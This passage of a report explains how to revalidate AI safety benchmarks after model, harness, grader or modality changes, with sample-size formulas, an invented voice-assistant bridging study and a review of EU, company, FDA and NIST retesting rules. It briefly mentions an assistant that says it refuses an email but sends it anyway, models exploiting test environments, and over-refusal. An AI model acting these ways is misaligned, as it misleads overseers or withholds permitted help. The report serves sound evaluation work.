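The rule for what counts as a failure can also stop working. A voice assistant starts speaking before it finishes composing its reply, so it might read out three steps of a recipe it should have withheld and then refuse to continue. A rule that looks for a refusal anywhere in the reply would pass it. If a rule checks only the words, it would also miss an assistant that refuses to send an email but sends it anyway.

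Chishti and colleagues propose that companies write down a separate requirement for each risk and block a model update until it meets all of them. In their example, at least 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations. Separate requirements prevent a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. When they tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, structured output changed more between models than database or login code did.

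They chose their thresholds by intuition, though, and leave open how many runs a decision needs. Even if a test allows no violations, a model that breaks the rule 11% of the time will still pass a test of 25 independent runs about one time in twenty.

When the metric no longer supports the old conclusion, the tester can sometimes keep the test and narrow the claim. For example, claiming that the assistant refuses the kinds of typed English requests in the test requires much less new evidence than claiming that it is safe to release.

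### Which evidence has to be renewed?

| What changed | What often carries over | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The definition of the construct and the harness | Repeated runs of both snapshots on the same items, a check for exposure to the items in training, and a small sample of human labels |
| Model family | The definition of the construct and items that nobody selected by a model's failures | Human labels for the new model's replies, a check of output limits and answer formats, and a check that easy and hard items still behave as such |
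| Harness | The items and the answer key | Runs of the old model in the new harness, and a look at how often replies reach a limit or exploit the environment |
| Grader | The old replies, if someone saved them | Both graders' verdicts on the same replies, and human labels where they disagree and on a sample where they agree |
| Modality | The topics, and the wording if it survives the conversion | Matched items in both forms, a check that the model understood them, human labels in the new form, and new items for harms that the old form could not contain |

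A release often changes several of these at once. All the relevant rows then apply, and the tester should vary one part at a time where possible, as in the crossed design for models and harnesses.

Even a small update can affect more than the first row, because a change in how the model declines requests can also change the grader's error rates. The human labels in that row are for detecting that change in error rates.

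### How many replies are enough?

To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

independent observations. Suppose the tester expects a judge to flag 20% of harmless replies and wants to know that rate to within 5 points. Then n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many.

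All 246 replies must be ones that people have labelled harmless, because the false-positive rate concerns only those. If 10% of replies are harmful, a random sample of about 273 will contain enough harmless ones. Estimating the share of harmful replies that the judge misses takes much more labelling. If that share is also about 20%, the tester needs 246 harmful replies and would have to label about 2,460 randomly chosen replies to find them.

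A different calculation applies when the tester hopes to see no failures. If 300 independent trials produce none, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Supporting the same bound takes 473 trials if there is one failure and 628 if there are two. The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, since adding trials until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic.

Repeated runs of one request are not independent trials. With *r* runs per request, the effective number of trials is roughly

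total trials / (1 + (*r* − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same request. Running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 trials, but if ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 55. No failures would then leave a bound of about 5%. Adding requests usually helps more than adding runs, although runs are still needed to see how consistently a model treats each request.

In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST recommends statistical models that estimate how much of the variation in benchmark scores comes from question difficulty and how much from other sources. NIST applied them to 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and found that they often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods.

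If the tester sampled only typed English requests, none of these formulas extends the result to speech, other languages or an attacker who adapts.

### A bridging study for a model that accepts speech

A bridging study links the scores of old and new systems, or old and new tests, by running them side by side. In a worked example with invented numbers, the company behind the voice assistant wants to know whether the new model gives harmful replies to fewer than 5% of the 300 requests, typed or spoken, and how it compares with the old model.

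1. The company writes down the 5% limit and the failure rule before it sees any results. Any harmful instruction in a reply counts as a failure, even if an apology follows.
2. It keeps all 300 old requests. Five people with different accents record each one, and a listener checks that the recordings preserve the meaning.
3. It runs both models on the typed requests, five times each, and the new model on the spoken requests, once per recording. This gives 1,500 replies in each of three conditions. The old model can't accept speech, so there is no fourth condition.
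4. It keeps the system prompt, output limit and judge the same, and switches off the tools. It also compares the old model's new results with its published score. If they differ by more than chance, something else has changed and the published score is no use as a baseline.
5. In each condition, people label every reply that the judge flags as harmful and a random 300 of the rest. They don't see the judge's verdict or the model's name, and they listen to spoken replies rather than reading transcripts.
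6. The company estimates the number of missed harmful replies from the random 300 and adds it to the confirmed ones.

| | Old model, typed | New model, typed | New model, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged by the judge | 126 (8.4%) | 182 (12.1%) | 384 (25.6%) |
| Flagged replies that people call harmful | 54 | 36 | 108 |
| Harmful replies among 300 unflagged ones | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful replies missed in total | 5 | 4 | 11 |
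| Estimated rate of harmful replies | 3.9% | 2.7% | 7.9% |

For speech, the judge did not flag 1,116 replies. A sample of 300 of these contained three harmful ones, which suggests about 11 among all 1,116. Adding the 108 harmful replies already counted gives about 119 out of 1,500, or 7.9%.

On typed requests, the judge's verdicts alone would have misled the company by making the new model look worse than the old one (12.1% against 8.4%). The human labels suggest the new model is slightly better. The judge flagged 146 harmless replies from the new model and 72 from the old one.

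Labelling every flagged reply is expensive, so the company might prefer to label 246 harmless spoken replies, estimate the judge's false-positive rate and apply the standard correction. The estimated rate is about 20%, plus or minus 5 percentage points. If the judge flags 90% of harmful replies, a false-positive rate of 15% would imply that 14% of spoken replies are harmful, while a rate of 25% would imply 1%. So 246 labels are enough to estimate the judge's false-positive rate but far too few to decide whether the model meets a 5% limit. If the company labels all 384 flagged replies, the main uncertainty about these 1,500 replies is how many harmful ones the judge did not flag. Allowing for those, about 7.4% to 9.4% of the replies are harmful.

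The company also has to estimate how much the results would vary with other requests of the same kind. It can resample the 300 requests many times, keeping all the replies to a request together, and recalculate the differences each time. If the difference between spoken and typed requests on the new model is 5.2 points, with an interval of 2 to 9, the new model is clearly more likely to give harmful replies to spoken requests than to typed ones. If the interval for the difference between the two models on typed requests runs from 4 points in the new model's favour to 1 point against it, the company can't yet claim an improvement.

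Three additions would make the study more useful:

- **A test of understanding:** the new model repeats each spoken request in a separate conversation, so that the company doesn't mistake mishearing for safety.
- **Harmless requests:** about 100 similar but harmless ones, typed and spoken, would show whether the new model avoids harm by refusing too much.
- **New requests:** about 100 that neither model's developers could have seen would help to detect exposure to the old ones.

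The study cannot cover harms that exist only in sound, such as imitating a relative's voice to ask for money. These harms have no typed version to link to, so they need a separate test with its own threshold.

In this example, the company can keep using the old test for typed requests, with fresh labels for the judge. It has to report the spoken results separately, and they fail the 5% limit. The three conditions required 1,592 human labels. At two minutes each, that is about 53 hours of labelling, or twice that if two people label every reply.

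### What do the rules require after a model changes?

The European Commission's Code has the most detailed retesting rules. It applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may also show compliance in other ways, and the Commission starts enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

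Under the Code, companies run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of training computation or a new group of users. They carry out a full risk assessment before release, and again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. Further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a new kind of use or a serious incident could give them such grounds. So could a development that undermines "the external validity of model evaluations", so a company may have to reassess an unchanged model because its test is out of date. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the reassessment, the company must finish it before releasing the change. Companies must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

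The Code's weakest point for benchmark validity is its exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the earlier one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no materially different risk scenarios and no known differences that would be expected to raise the risk. Suppose a new model reasons for so long that it reaches the output limit before it answers. It would score low and seem to qualify. The Code requires state-of-the-art tests and a safety margin, so a careful company would catch this. But a model that qualifies is also exempt from testing by independent evaluators, who might have caught the problem if the company missed it.

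Company policies use broader triggers for new assessments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the versions that applied in November 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic has since replaced it with version 3.0, which relies on regular Risk Reports. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 covers new frontier models and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers significant deployment changes, such as allowing fine-tuning, that make an earlier report inapplicable. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 calls for another risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs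 materially better.

These triggers mostly depend on a gain in capability. But a model can become worse at refusing without becoming more capable, and the company may need the old benchmark to detect a gain. OpenAI's rule on deployment is the closest to a check on whether the threat model has changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe future changes when they first apply for approval. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, the plan must say how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is useful because the manufacturer commits to its tests and pass marks before it sees the results. But the plan covers only changes that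 the manufacturer foresaw. If a hospital product is built on another company's language model, that company may change the model in a way the plan doesn't cover.

NIST's guidance on benchmark testing is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. A comment from Princeton notes that the draft asks testers to define their objectives and choose benchmarks to match, but concentrates on capabilities. It urges NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, leaves out refusal testing, most questions specific to agents, and the interpretation of results. The NAAIMES document therefore offers little help with the hardest questions in moving a refusal test to a voice assistant with tools.

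| Rule | What triggers new testing | Main gap for old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Release, a material change in the model or its use, an incident, or doubts about the evaluations | The exemption for similar models relies on benchmark scores |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Refusals can worsen without either |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A new frontier model, a large gain in capability or a significant change in deployment | The company judges whether its earlier report still applies |
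| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A first release, meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Someone must first measure the gain correctly |
| FDA change plans | Each planned change, tested as agreed | Changes that nobody planned fall outside the agreement |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | No binding trigger | Its focus on capabilities |

The rules rarely specify how to show that a test still works. The EU Code comes closest, because it requires evidence that results are accurate in the test and a fair guide to behaviour outside it. It suggests methods such as larger samples, repeated runs and a description of how the test differs from real conditions, but it does not prescribe a bridging study. The rules also address developers of frontier models or medical devices, so a firm that builds a customer-service bot on someone else's model will usually have to write its own rules.

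### Full revalidation or spot checks?

*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes one of the strictest policies, for AI agents in banks. When a supplier changes the underlying model, the bank immediately suspends the agent, discards its old baseline and runs the full set of tests again. For the riskiest agents, the new baseline needs at least 500 records of the agent's reasoning. The two upper risk tiers allow no exceptions. An edit to the system prompt also triggers the tests.

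Suspending a system after an update is reasonable for an agent that can execute trades without human approval, but for a tool that summarises meetings, the suspension might do more harm than the update. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their system only in a simulation of 17 agents with artificial data, so they don't know how much the system would cost or how many real failures it would prevent. The EU Code is more permissive because it lets companies reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

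A spot check can detect common errors fairly reliably. Suppose a judge used to flag 5% of harmless replies. After an update, people spend an hour or two labelling 60 replies from the new model as harmless, and the company orders a full review if the judge flagged eight or more of them. If the rate has risen to 20%, this check catches the change about 93% of the time. If the rate is still 5%, the company orders a needless review about 1% of the time.

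The same check is nearly useless for rare harms. If a model now gives harmful replies to 1% of requests instead of 0.1%, a sample of 60 replies still has about a 55% chance of containing no harmful ones. Reuse with spot checks therefore works best for graders, formats and ordinary abilities, and works badly for catastrophic risks, where failures are rare and even one is unacceptable.

The alarm level also has to fit the sample size. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor compares the average of 500 old records with the average of 100 new ones. When they set the alarm level by comparing two halves of the old records, 250 in each, the monitor flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the riskiest tier instead of the intended 5%. An average of 100 records varies more than an average of 250, so the alarm level was too low. Setting it with samples of 500 and 100 drawn from the old records solved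 the problem.

A sensible compromise is to run a spot check after every update and a bridging study after larger changes, such as a new input type, new tools or a new group of users. A failed spot check would also justify a bridging study, as would a result close to the threshold, where a small error in the test could reverse the decision. But if an assistant complies with 0.2% of harmful requests and the limit is 5%, the test could understate the rate tenfold without changing the decision.

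### Should developers publish results for every item?

Many of these checks require a record of which items a model passed, which published scores don't include. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should publish the result for each item, along with the model's replies and the test conditions. They have started a public collection called OpenEval.

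Their main argument is that a total score doesn't show why it changed. Average scores on MMLU have kept rising, but without results for each question, nobody can tell whether models improved, the questions became too easy, or the answers leaked into training data. Totals also make it easier to keep using a test that is no longer useful. Jiang and colleagues report that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test of offensive output, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT. Researchers continued to use it widely after 2024.

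Item-level results also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two models each score about 80% on 500 questions. From the totals alone, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the item results show that the models differ on only 40 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. Outsiders could also use item results to drop faulty items and recalculate every old score. They could look for items that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones, since those items may have a wrong answer key.

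The strongest objection to publishing the items is that it makes it easier to train later models on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that instead tests models on data they could not have seen. For safety tests, publishing a model's successful replies to harmful requests may also be dangerous.

Developers could avoid much of this by publishing a table of passes and failures with a code number for each item, and giving the items' text only to vetted researchers. Anyone could then use the table to compare models item by item, recalculate scores after dropping items, and find items with unusual results. But without the text, the public could not see why an item's results are unusual or find a fault in the grading, as engineers did with SWE-bench Verified.

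Current rules require much less. Under the EU Code, a company must give regulators at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. If a judge misgrades 20% of replies, five random examples will all be correctly graded about a third of the time.
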